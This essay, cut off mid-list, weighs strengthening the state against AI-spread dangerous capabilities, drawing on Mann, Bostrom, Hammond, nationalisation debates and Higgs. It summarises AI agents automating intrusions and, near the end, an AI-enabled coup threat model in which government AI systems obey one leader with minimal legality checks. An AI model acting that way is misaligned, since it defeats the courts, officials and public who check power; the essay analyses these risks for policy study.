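# Should the state be strengthened to deal with AI that puts dangerous power in many hands, and what would that do to checks and balances?

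## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) may let small groups do harm that once took the resources of a government. One response is to strengthen the state so that officials can find out who has this ability, stop them in time and control the companies that build the most capable systems. The worry is that the same powers would let a government, or whoever commands it, escape control by courts, legislatures and voters. People on both sides of this dispute often mean different things by "power" and "strong state", so these terms need defining before the arguments are discussed.

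### One technology, two dangers

Attacks on hospitals show how much harm a small group can do through a computer network. On 26 October 2026 a breach was discovered at the University of New Mexico's Health Sciences Center, whose health system runs the state's only top-level trauma centre. About 40 minutes later staff were told to shut down and unplug their computers, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). The university sent ambulances elsewhere and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, as the Associated Press reported in *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). An extortion group calling itself BYOD claimed the attack. This was a fairly mild case, since all the hospitals were open again by the end of the day. Such attacks are common. The National's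 *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) cites a US Health Management Academy count of more than 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026.

Neither account of the New Mexico attack reports that the intruders used AI to get in, but AI increases the number of people who could do the same. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) summarises an FBI advisory of 13 November 2026 on ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a network to find its weak points. Several AI agents use outside language models to turn an operator's instructions into tasks. The FBI said that the tool lets attackers with limited expertise automate several stages of an intrusion, and that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Health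 care was among the sectors under attack, though the advisory names no hospital breached this way. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had already described a single criminal who used its programming tool to harvest passwords and penetrate networks, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, some of them in health care and emergency services. None of these sources documents a case in which a novice used an AI tool and an emergency department closed as a result, but each of those steps has been seen separately.

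Cameras, phone records and tax files already hold much of what a government would want to know if it set out to watch every citizen, but governments have lacked enough people to read it all. AI might do that reading. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) discusses this under the heading of legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how far a state can see and record the society it governs. Bullock, Hammond and Krier forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people on all decision-making tasks, could let governments follow and predict individual behaviour in real time from vast streams of data. Today's evidence is narrower. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents among the operations that the company disrupted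 between December 2025 and August 2026. A government bent on staying in power would probably begin with dissidents, but watching them is far short of watching everyone.

The hospital attack is an example of *proliferation of power*, in which many actors gain the means of serious harm or influence, here through AI. Total surveillance is an example of *concentration of power*, in which so few actors hold such means that others can no longer restrain them.

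Criminals and state spies have used the same family of AI models. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes affiliates of a criminal collective, ShinyHunters, who took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another operator, whose methods Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, took over the WhatsApp accounts of former senior Ukrainian officials, gained access to people's live camera streams and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools that once separated state-sponsored operations from individuals. The company is reporting on its own customers and says it chose its most notable cases, so the report is better evidence of what is possible than of how often such attacks happen.

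Older technologies also moved between the state and the rest of society. The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, gives the example of writing. Scribes at city storehouses in Mesopotamia first used it to record who owned what and who owed what to the community, and for a long time literacy stayed within the bureaucracy and supported despotic empires. By about 1000 BC, simpler alphabets had spread it to traders, village priests and loose federations such as the Phoenicians and the Greeks, whose power came to rival that of the empires. In the other direction, the Soviet state used methods of communication, surveillance and accounting similar to those that private firms had pioneered in the West. Mann concludes that virtually no technique of power belongs by nature either to the state or to the rest of society.

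Proliferation and concentration can occur together, so less of one does not necessarily mean more of the other. ARTEX is an example. After reports of misuse, the original copy disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, but other copies stayed in circulation. By early November researchers had counted more than 1,600 exposed installations, an unknown number of them in criminal use. The tool draws on language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, so much of the underlying capability still comes from a few firms even though the means of attack have spread to many people.

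### What makes a state strong

*State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including its ability to gather information, tax, inspect, enforce and respond. For example, a legislature can require AI developers to report dangerous capabilities, but the state has the capacity to carry out that law only if officials can understand the reports, verify them and act in time.

Capacity in this sense doesn't cover who makes the decisions or whether anyone can stop them. To remove this ambiguity, Mann distinguished two kinds of state power that people conflate in everyday speech.

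*Despotic power* is what rulers can do without society's consent or negotiation with it. Mann illustrates it with the Red Queen, who can shout for someone's head and get it if the person is at hand, but whose subjects are fairly safe once out of her sight. *Infrastructural power* is a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. It is close to what most writers now call state capacity. A modern tax office has this power over nearly everyone. It can assess income and take its share at the source, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850.

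A state can have much or little of either, which gives four combinations. Mann named them and offers them as ideal types that real states only approximate.

| Despotic power | Infrastructural power | Type | Historical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Feudal | Twelfth-century European kingdoms. Even the strongest absorbed less than 2% of the economy's output and raised armies of at most 10,000 to 20,000 men, sometimes for only 30 days |
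| High | Low | Imperial | The Roman Empire. The emperor's powers had few limits in principle, but an army could march only about 100 miles without fresh supplies, and daily rule depended on local notables |
| Low | High | Bureaucratic | Britain in the Second World War. Its leaders answered to Parliament and could still mobilise most of society |
| High | High | Authoritarian | The Soviet Union. All significant social power had to pass through the state's chain of command |

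Three of these four rows could be called a "strong state," though they have little in common. People who want a government that can secure hospitals and inspect AI laboratories are asking for infrastructural power, while people who fear a strong state are usually thinking of despotic power, or of both together.

Mann judged that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society for the war as fully as Britain did. If he is right, a state strengthened to deal with AI does not need to escape control to be effective, and may even become less effective if it does. He also found that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has gone up and down in every period.

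Infrastructural power can still be harmful. Mann added that the more of it a state has, the more likely despotic power becomes over individuals and perhaps over marginal groups. His account of how despotism arises is a reason for caution about giving the state new tools. Groups in society grant the state central powers because those powers are useful to them, then find that they cannot control it. In agrarian societies the process tended to reverse itself, because the officials and soldiers who carried the state's resources into the provinces ended up keeping them. Mann left open whether this still happened in industrial states. A state whose agents are software would have fewer people who could keep its resources for themselves.

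### Formal and informal checks

*Checks and balances* are arrangements by which one holder of power can question, block or remove another. Constitutional government relies on several of them, and they do different jobs:

- A legislature makes the laws, controls public money and can call officials to explain themselves. In parliamentary systems it can also dismiss the government.
- Courts can rule that an act of government is unlawful and order officials to stop.
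- Elections let the public remove its rulers at known intervals without violence.
- Federalism leaves some police, taxes and lawmaking with states or provinces, so that the centre does not command everything.
- A free press can neither block nor remove anyone. It finds things out and publishes them, and without it the other institutions often would not know what to ask about.

Bullock and colleagues include most of these in their list of what sustains free societies, together with individual rights and competitive markets. They warn that such institutions do not enforce themselves and rest on a balance between state and society that depends partly on the technology of the day.

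*Accountability* is the duty to give reasons to someone who can impose consequences. A surveillance agency that publishes an annual report is still unaccountable if nobody has the authority to act on it. Accountability is narrower than a check, because a check doesn't require anyone to give reasons. For example, a second chamber can block a bill by voting it down without any explanation.

Rulers also face a check that no constitution has to create, because they need other people's cooperation. Soldiers have to obey the order to fire, officials have to process the arrests, and taxpayers have to produce something to tax. When enough of them refuse, the order fails, regardless of the law. Mann's emperors always faced this constraint because they could govern only through local notables. Industrial economies may have strengthened it. Bullock and colleagues cite an argument by van Noort that large-scale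 manufacturing employment makes mass protest both more likely and more costly to suppress, which strengthens the public against an autocratic elite. This restraint is cruder than accountability, because a ruler who fears a mutiny faces consequences but owes nobody an explanation. AI could erode it more directly than other restraints, by doing the work of the people on whom a ruler depends.

### Strong at what, against whom, answerable to whom

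Using these terms, we can split the question of whether to strengthen the state into three smaller ones. A proposal that doesn't answer all three is hard to judge.

The state could be strengthened in several ways. In response to ARTEX, the FBI issued a warning, advised organisations to restrict access to their systems and keep their logs, and asked victims to report. A stronger state might set security standards for hospitals and pay for them, or inspect AI developers before they release a model. It might also take up preventive policing, which means stopping individuals or small groups before they act, with very high reliability. All of these take capacity, but only preventive policing requires knowing what very large numbers of innocent people are doing, so someone can support the hospital standards without supporting the surveillance.

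A proposal to strengthen the state needs to specify whom the state should be strong against. Mann observed that capitalist democracies are strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups but feeble in relation to dominant ones. New powers may therefore fall hardest on the people least able to resist them, while frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, negotiate how the powers apply to them. Foreign governments require a different kind of strength, since closer monitoring of a country's own citizens would do little against an espionage service that works from abroad.

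There is also the question of whom the state should answer to. Two governments might each be able to shut down an AI service within the hour, but in one, officials must justify the order to a judge within days and publish their reasons, while in the other, the president decides alone. Both have the same infrastructural power, but only the second has gained despotic power. Automation makes accountability harder. Bullock pointed out in a commentary for ARI, a US policy organisation, that the more decisions a government hands to algorithms, the less clear it becomes who has to answer for them.

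People answer this question in four ways. The first is to strengthen the state because, according to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, some level of technology would devastate civilization by default unless policing and global governance became far stronger. The second is to keep the state limited, on the grounds that a government with such powers is the greater danger because nobody could reliably take them back. The third is to spread defences by putting better security, medicine and AI tools into many hands, so that attacks fail without a central authority watching everyone. The fourth is to strengthen state and society together so that each can still restrain the other, a balance that Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the narrow corridor.

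## The case for a stronger state

People who want a stronger state to deal with AI are extending an argument that Thomas Hobbes made in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 as the English civil wars were ending. Hobbes held that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Without a power above them, people have reason to fear one another, and some will strike first to be safe. His remedy was for everyone to give up the right to use force as they saw fit and to authorise a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, restates the argument in economic terms in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He argues that one person's freedom of action creates negative externalities, or harms to others, and that the more power technology gives each person,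 the more room there is for conflict. Where those harms are large, Hammond expects either civil conflict or harsh enforcement.

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

- AI will give many people the means to do catastrophic harm.
- A few of those people will want to do it.
- The threat of punishment won't stop them, and punishing them afterwards won't repair the damage.
- Only a state can reliably find and stop them beforehand.

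If all four are true, the state needs powers of detection and intervention that it lacks today.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated these premises more precisely and more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

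Bostrom attributes this to luck, using nuclear weapons as his example. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would happen if anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because other physicists would rediscover it. Nor could they remove glass, metal and batteries from the economy. Extortionists, nihilists and merely curious people would destroy many cities.

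Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of the population, a 15% death toll is more than double that of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The attacks on hospitals that AI tools might make easier would do far less damage than this.

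The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- **Limited capacity for global governance.** Countries have no reliable way to solve shared problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
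- **Diverse motivations.** Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Civilization could be vulnerable in four ways, which Bostrom numbers as follows.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
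| 2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do so | "Safe first strike": missile submarines are easy to track and launches are hard to detect, so whichever superpower attacks first survives |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the combined damage is devastating | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
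| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who think its benefits outweigh its costs cause devastation by accident | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter |

Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much each use destroys. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive in a world where five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

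Bostrom doesn't claim that AI is a black ball. He regards the hypothesis itself as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The AI dangers he mentions mostly come from competition between states or developers. He lists AI among the technologies that might create a "safe first strike", and he describes how a leading developer might launch a system before it is safe to keep a more reckless rival from taking the lead. Stronger domestic policing would do little about either danger. He suspects it could even make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Anyone who cites Bostrom in support of stronger policing of AI therefore has to show that AI will put mass destruction within reach of individuals.

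### Bostrom's ways out, and what he concludes

A vulnerable world would not necessarily be doomed. Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise it:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that the population no longer contains the usual human range of them.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom finds little promise in restricting technology or changing motives. Halting technology would mean ending nearly all invention, which he would count as a catastrophe in itself. He still favours avoiding especially dangerous research and developing protective technologies first. Changing motives would do little against a Type 1 vulnerability, because in the worst cases one willing person is enough to cause a disaster. Narrower measures also have gaps, since secrecy fails when other scientists rediscover the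 secret, controls on materials fail when the ingredients are everywhere, and deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught. He concludes that a general solution needs preventive policing for dangers from individuals and global governance for dangers from states. Some dangers need both, because if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, every country would have to police its citizens effectively, including countries whose constitutions protect privacy.

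He illustrates how intensive such policing could become with a scheme he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

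Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person per year. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He assumes the price might fall to $140 and does not base the figure on a working system. He thinks savings on ordinary crime might more than cover the cost.

Bostrom argues against waiting for a specific danger before building such a system, because it would take many years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. States could build the capacity early and leave most of it unused. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. One safeguard he suggests is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates and each official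 sees only the information they need. He leaves open whether anyone could make the safeguards work. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one from being built in a panic.

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the arguments on the other side and does not say whether they outweigh it.

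Bostrom's reason is also narrow, because it only supports giving the state the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. Surveillance would be hard to confine to such acts, since a camera that records someone assembling a bomb would also record someone printing leaflets. In a note, Bostrom describes how the state itself could cause devastation if AI police and robot workers let a ruler kill much of the population without fear of revolt or economic collapse. He adds that such a ruler would often have less reason to do so, because the police would already keep him in power and automation would make everyone cheaper to support.

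### How many attacks would the state have to stop?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves and can't be deterred. A hypothetical example illustrates how much policing even a group this small could require.

Suppose that AI makes a million people able to cause a catastrophe, that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting it in a given year, and that every attempt succeeds unless the state stops it. On average there will be ten attempts a year. To keep the chance of a catastrophe near 1% a year, the state has to stop about 99.9% of attempts, leaving an expected 0.01 successes a year.

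If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of successes.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes per year | Chance of a catastrophe within a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The state also has to avoid arresting innocent people. Suppose its system catches 99.9% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else each year. Among the million able people, it would flag the ten plotters and about 1,000 innocent people, or a hundred for each plotter. Bostrom suggests that the public might accept jailing people at that ratio after a few great cities were destroyed. But if officials can't tell who the able people are and have to watch a whole country of 300 million, the same error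 rate would produce about 300,000 false alarms a year.

The example assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers may copy one another. Bostrom expects that after a first attack, the idea would be familiar everywhere. If copying only bunches attempts together without making them more common, the risk barely changes. With 100 attempts every tenth year and none in between, a state that stops 99.9% of them still faces an average risk of just under 1% a year. Copying is more dangerous if one success inspires more attempts, or if attackers share a method that the police can't detect. With such a method in use, the police would miss many attempts at once, however good their record had been.

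The 1 in 100,000 figure is a guess, and the required interception rate is very sensitive to it. At 1 in a million, there would be one attempt a year, and stopping 99% of attempts would keep the yearly risk at 1%. The calculation also assumes that motives are fixed, but government policy might change them. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule drives more people into the apocalyptic residual. If heavy surveillance had that effect and doubled the number of attempts, a state that stopped 99.9% of them would face a yearly risk of about 2%. It would have to stop 99.95% to get back to 1%.

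Bostrom doubts that improving people's motives would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, so the number of willing attackers needed to devastate civilization is uncertain by several powers of ten, and having half as many attackers makes little difference on that scale. Halving also does little in the invented example if there is no policing, since five attempts a year are almost as certain to cause a catastrophe as ten. But if the state already stops 99.9% of attempts, halving their number halves the remaining risk, from 1% to 0.5%. Work on motives is therefore more useful alongside policing than in place of it.

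The least realistic assumption is that every attempt succeeds unless the state stops it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and neither came close to devastating civilization. If only one attempt in a hundred would succeed without state interference, the state could reach the 1% target by stopping 90% of attempts. Stopping 90% would also be enough if only 10,000 people were able to try, instead of a million.

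The expected number of catastrophes is the product of four numbers: how many people are able to cause one, how likely each is to try, how likely an attempt is to work, and the share of attempts that the state fails to stop. Cutting any of these tenfold cuts the total tenfold, so near-perfect policing is necessary only if little can be done about the other three. That is true by definition in the "easy nukes" scenario, but for AI it depends on how fast dangerous capabilities spread and how well defences work.

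### Measures short of watching everyone

Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures. In biology, governments could track key materials and equipment, check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and require suppliers to verify who their customers are. They could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own machines that synthesise it. These measures limit how many people could carry out an attack, and they don't require monitoring everyone else. They work best in the early years of a dangerous technology, when using it still requires special skills or equipment. For AI, that period would end once someone released an open-weight model with the dangerous capability, because anyone could then download and run it. Bostrom warns that partial measures cover only some dangers and that their protection may be temporary.

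Ćirković's comment, one of at least five published replies to Bostrom, proposes two additions to Bostrom's policies. He objects to the picture of invention as random draws from an urn, because new technologies build on existing ones. Experts could therefore map the "tech tree" and identify dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compares this to repairing a car, for which a mechanic needs to know how the main parts work together and which ones tend to fail, but not every part in detail. With such a map, governments could restrict a few lines of research instead of monitoring the whole population. Ćirković acknowledges that existing methods are far from producing a comprehensive map. A good map would also show attackers where to look, and Bostrom had already noted that studying risks can increase them by producing dangerous information.

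The other proposal is to shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalising people. Repression can turn people against humanity, which Ćirković calls the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She is an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel illustrates how this could happen, but it isn't evidence of how often it does. If the effect is large, mass surveillance would stop more attacks but also create more people who want to carry them out.

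### Could a weak state protect freedom?

Bostrom's case depends on the possibility of a catastrophe, but Hammond's is about how societies keep order when a technology gives everyone new powers, and it applies even if no catastrophe is coming.

Hammond asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothes. The glasses could reveal a friend's tumour, but they would also ruin privacy. Society could accept nudity and new privacy norms, or adapt physically with lead underwear and thicker walls. Or the state could ban or regulate the glasses and build what Hammond calls an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect them and punish violators. He doesn't expect voluntary restraint to last, since each person gains from having the glasses whatever others do. He thinks AI is barely different, because it can already locate people through walls by their effect on WiFi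 signals and work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States responded in all three ways. The government fortified airports and expanded surveillance under the Patriot Act, and the public changed its habits. Hammond thinks the country overreacted. He points out that the security measures outlasted the fear that produced them, and that officials later repurposed them for domestic threats. He would rather speed up defensive uses of AI, so that adapting is easier than enforcing.

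Hammond's historical parallel is the printing press. The press was about two centuries old when the English Civil War began in 1642, but the amount of printed material was only then starting to grow quickly. Parliament's control over printing all but collapsed in 1643, religious dissenters found one another more easily, and the conflict over who held legitimate authority ended with the execution of the king. In his account, the upheavals that followed the spread of printing eventually produced centralised nation-states with armies and professional tax collectors. He expects AI to be at least as destabilising. He grants that the war had many causes, so it can't prove that printing led to stronger states. The delay of two centuries also makes it hard to say when AI would have comparable effects.

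Hammond then argues that individual rights have historically depended on strong central government. In medieval Europe, freedom meant not being a serf or a slave, and liberty meant a lord's right to govern his own estate. Rights that belonged to individuals emerged later, together with states that could raise taxes, administer their territory and apply impersonal laws. A tenant's rights against a landlord, for example, have little effect unless a court can overrule the landlord. Hammond cites Afghanistan as a modern state so weak that the Taliban could take over the job of providing order. In Mann's terms, Hammond is arguing that individual rights depend on infrastructural power. But the Soviet Union had plenty of it too, so it is at most a necessary condition.

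Technology has expanded this kind of power before. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the spread of railways and telegraphs across the United States between 1817 and 1905. The federal bureaucracy grew as these networks made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. AI could make monitoring much easier still.

In the third essay, Hammond describes what might happen if the US government hardly adapts to AI. Security and other public services would pass to private organisations that work like airports, where people give up certain rights to enter. Neighbourhoods would run their own drones and facial recognition, and private arbitrators would replace overloaded courts. This could involve just as much surveillance as a strong state, with fewer legal limits. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment would let a defendant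 refuse to take the test. But an employer could secretly analyse a recording of an employee's face, and the law against compulsory polygraph tests at work would be unenforceable. The scenario is speculative and runs past 2040, but it challenges the idea that people stay free as long as the government stays weak. Hammond prefers a state that is strong but constrained, which is much closer to Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor than to Bostrom's Panopticon.

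### Public ownership of frontier developers

A state could also focus on the few frontier developers rather than the millions of people who might misuse their models. The most far-reaching option is to own the companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He cites the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

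Ackerman doesn't fully trust such forecasts, which he says many people suspect of inflating the companies' value. He argues that the public can't see inside the laboratories, so it can't tell whether they are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. Regulation on the industry's terms doesn't reassure him either, because he says Anthropic's draft bill would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

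Many readers thought Ackerman (2026) was proposing a bailout. Three days later, he replied in a new preface, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get nothing. He calls nationalization "a sovereignty question" and suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. But the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* raises this objection to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. It values that stake at about $2.5 trillion.

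In May 2026, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, made a more limited proposal to nationalise parts of the AI industry. The podcast episode DBS's *Kopi Time E178* lists their arguments as public safety, strategic importance, fair distribution and a "common imperative". Vikram Khanna's *Who should own AI?* (2026) summarises the case as three arguments before replying to it. The first is that AI, like nuclear technology, can be both useful and catastrophic, and governments keep nuclear technology under state control. The second is that a handful of companies could turn their economic power into political power. The third is that the public deserves a share of the returns because it paid for much of the early research and produced the training data. A tax could provide that share without the state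 running any laboratories, so the case for a stronger state depends on the arguments about safety and power.

Khanna replies that the state would do better to regulate AI than to own it. Guards can fence off a reactor and inspectors can check for missing uranium, but AI consists of code and know-how that has already spread to universities, open repositories and other countries. He also expects government laboratories to be slower and less inventive. He accepts that the nuclear analogy has some force for frontier models, though not for data centres or the thousands of companies that build applications. His point about the spread of AI counts against regulation as well as ownership, because in neither role could the state recall a model from millions of laptops. It would have to act before a dangerous model got out.

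The stronger argument for having the state regulate AI companies rather than own them is that doing both creates a conflict of interest. Senator Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public should help decide how AI develops. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which opposes his plan, reports that the companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, giving the government votes, board seats and the power to block decisions. The same government would be responsible for regulating them. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders warn in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) that companies that give up shares would expect to get more back through policies that protect the government's investment.

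One way to reduce the conflict of interest is to separate ownership from control. Kalash's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* proposes a ring-fenced public fund with limited voting rights, so that political leaders can't use its shares to control AI systems or influence regulators. But a state with few votes could not use its shares to stop a dangerous project. Public ownership also isn't needed to address Ackerman's complaint that nobody can see inside the laboratories, since a law could give inspectors the right to enter. Ownership offers more than inspection only if the government would make safer decisions than the companies do.

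The history of nuclear weapons gives mixed evidence for a stronger state. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no private group is believed to have ever had one, partly because of treaties and efforts against proliferation. But the US government continued the Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat and gave little weight to the many scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy. By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union together had about 70,000 warheads.

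## The case against giving governments more power

Opponents of a stronger state can accept that AI may give many people dangerous power. They think a government powerful enough to stop every attacker would be more dangerous than the attackers. They have three main reasons: governments keep powers they took in an emergency, AI will free rulers from needing other people's cooperation, and governments have killed far more people than private groups have. Someone could accept all three and still want more safety inspectors, because not all of these reasons count against every kind of state power.

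### Powers that outlast the emergency

The economist Robert Higgs developed the first reason in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US government grew. According to the Independent Institute, a libertarian research organisation, the government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures. Higgs attributes much of this growth to national crises, above all the two world wars and the Great Depression.

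He describes a ratchet with five stages. Government grows slowly in normal times, expands quickly when a crisis begins, keeps its new powers while the crisis lasts, gives up some of them afterwards, and then resumes its slow growth from a higher level. Testing the theory requires comparing government after the crisis with what it would have become without one, since it might have grown anyway.

According to *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009), some emergency agencies keep operating after a crisis, some emergency laws remain in force, and courts treat their wartime decisions as precedents in peacetime. Above all, it argues, the public comes out of the crisis with different ideas about what government should do. For example, Congress gave the president control over financial transactions in 1917 for the war with Germany, and Franklin Roosevelt used the same law in peacetime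 to close every bank in the country in 1933. Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which Ackerman wants to use against AI companies, for the Korean War in 1950 and has renewed it more than 50 times.

One objection is that governments have also given up wartime powers. Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, which had made it a crime to abuse the government in print or speech, less than three years after passing it. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939. In 1950 a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost in court, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for routinely demanding cards, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

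Econlib (2014) quotes a broader objection from the economist Tyler Cowen. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing well before 1914. If he is right, crises may have affected when governments grew more than how large they became.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that emergencies ratchet up government power. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they ask what mechanism would stop a later government from handing powers back, and why a lasting increase would be bad if it did happen. Vermeule (2008) grants that presidents usually gain authority in emergencies, but thinks the real question is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. This matters for AI because the danger may be permanent.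 If anyone can download a model that helps them attack hospitals, governments may keep a power to prevent such attacks because they still need it.

Higgs can reply that he predicted partial repeal, since it is the fourth stage in his account. He also argues that figures on spending and staff miss much of what persists. His example in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* is Henry Stimson, who connected the American imperialists of the late nineteenth century to the officials who ran the Cold War, many of whom had worked for or with him. Sweden is harder for Higgs to answer because it suggests that government can grow without crises, though it doesn't refute the narrower claim that emergency powers tend to stay.

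AI could make emergency powers more likely to outlast the emergency. During the Second World War, the US Office of Censorship employed more than 14,000 people to read mail and monitor cables, and the government had good reason to stop paying them when the war ended. Software that reads messages would cost much less to keep running, so the government would face less pressure to shut it down.

Higgs proposes changing how the public thinks about emergencies and redesigning government institutions so that poorly justified measures are harder to adopt. These remedies make sense only if rules can restrain new powers. The ratchet is therefore mainly a reason against powers that a government takes in a hurry and without an end date. It also lends some support to Bostrom's suggestion that states should prepare in calm times, because a legislature can write an expiry date into a law more easily before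 a disaster than after one. The ratchet would count against all strengthening of the state only if no court, election or expiry date could ever take a power back.

### Rulers who no longer need other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what could happen if AI did the work of the soldiers, officials and employees even dictators depend on. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, together with robots that can replace soldiers. They wrote in April 2025 that AI was still far from this. They do not estimate how many leaders would want to seize power.

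They identify three developments that would make a coup more likely:

- AI workers could be openly loyal to one leader. A president might demand that government systems put his instructions first and check only minimally whether they are legal. A human official can resign, leak the order or carry it out slowly, but a system built this way would do none of these.
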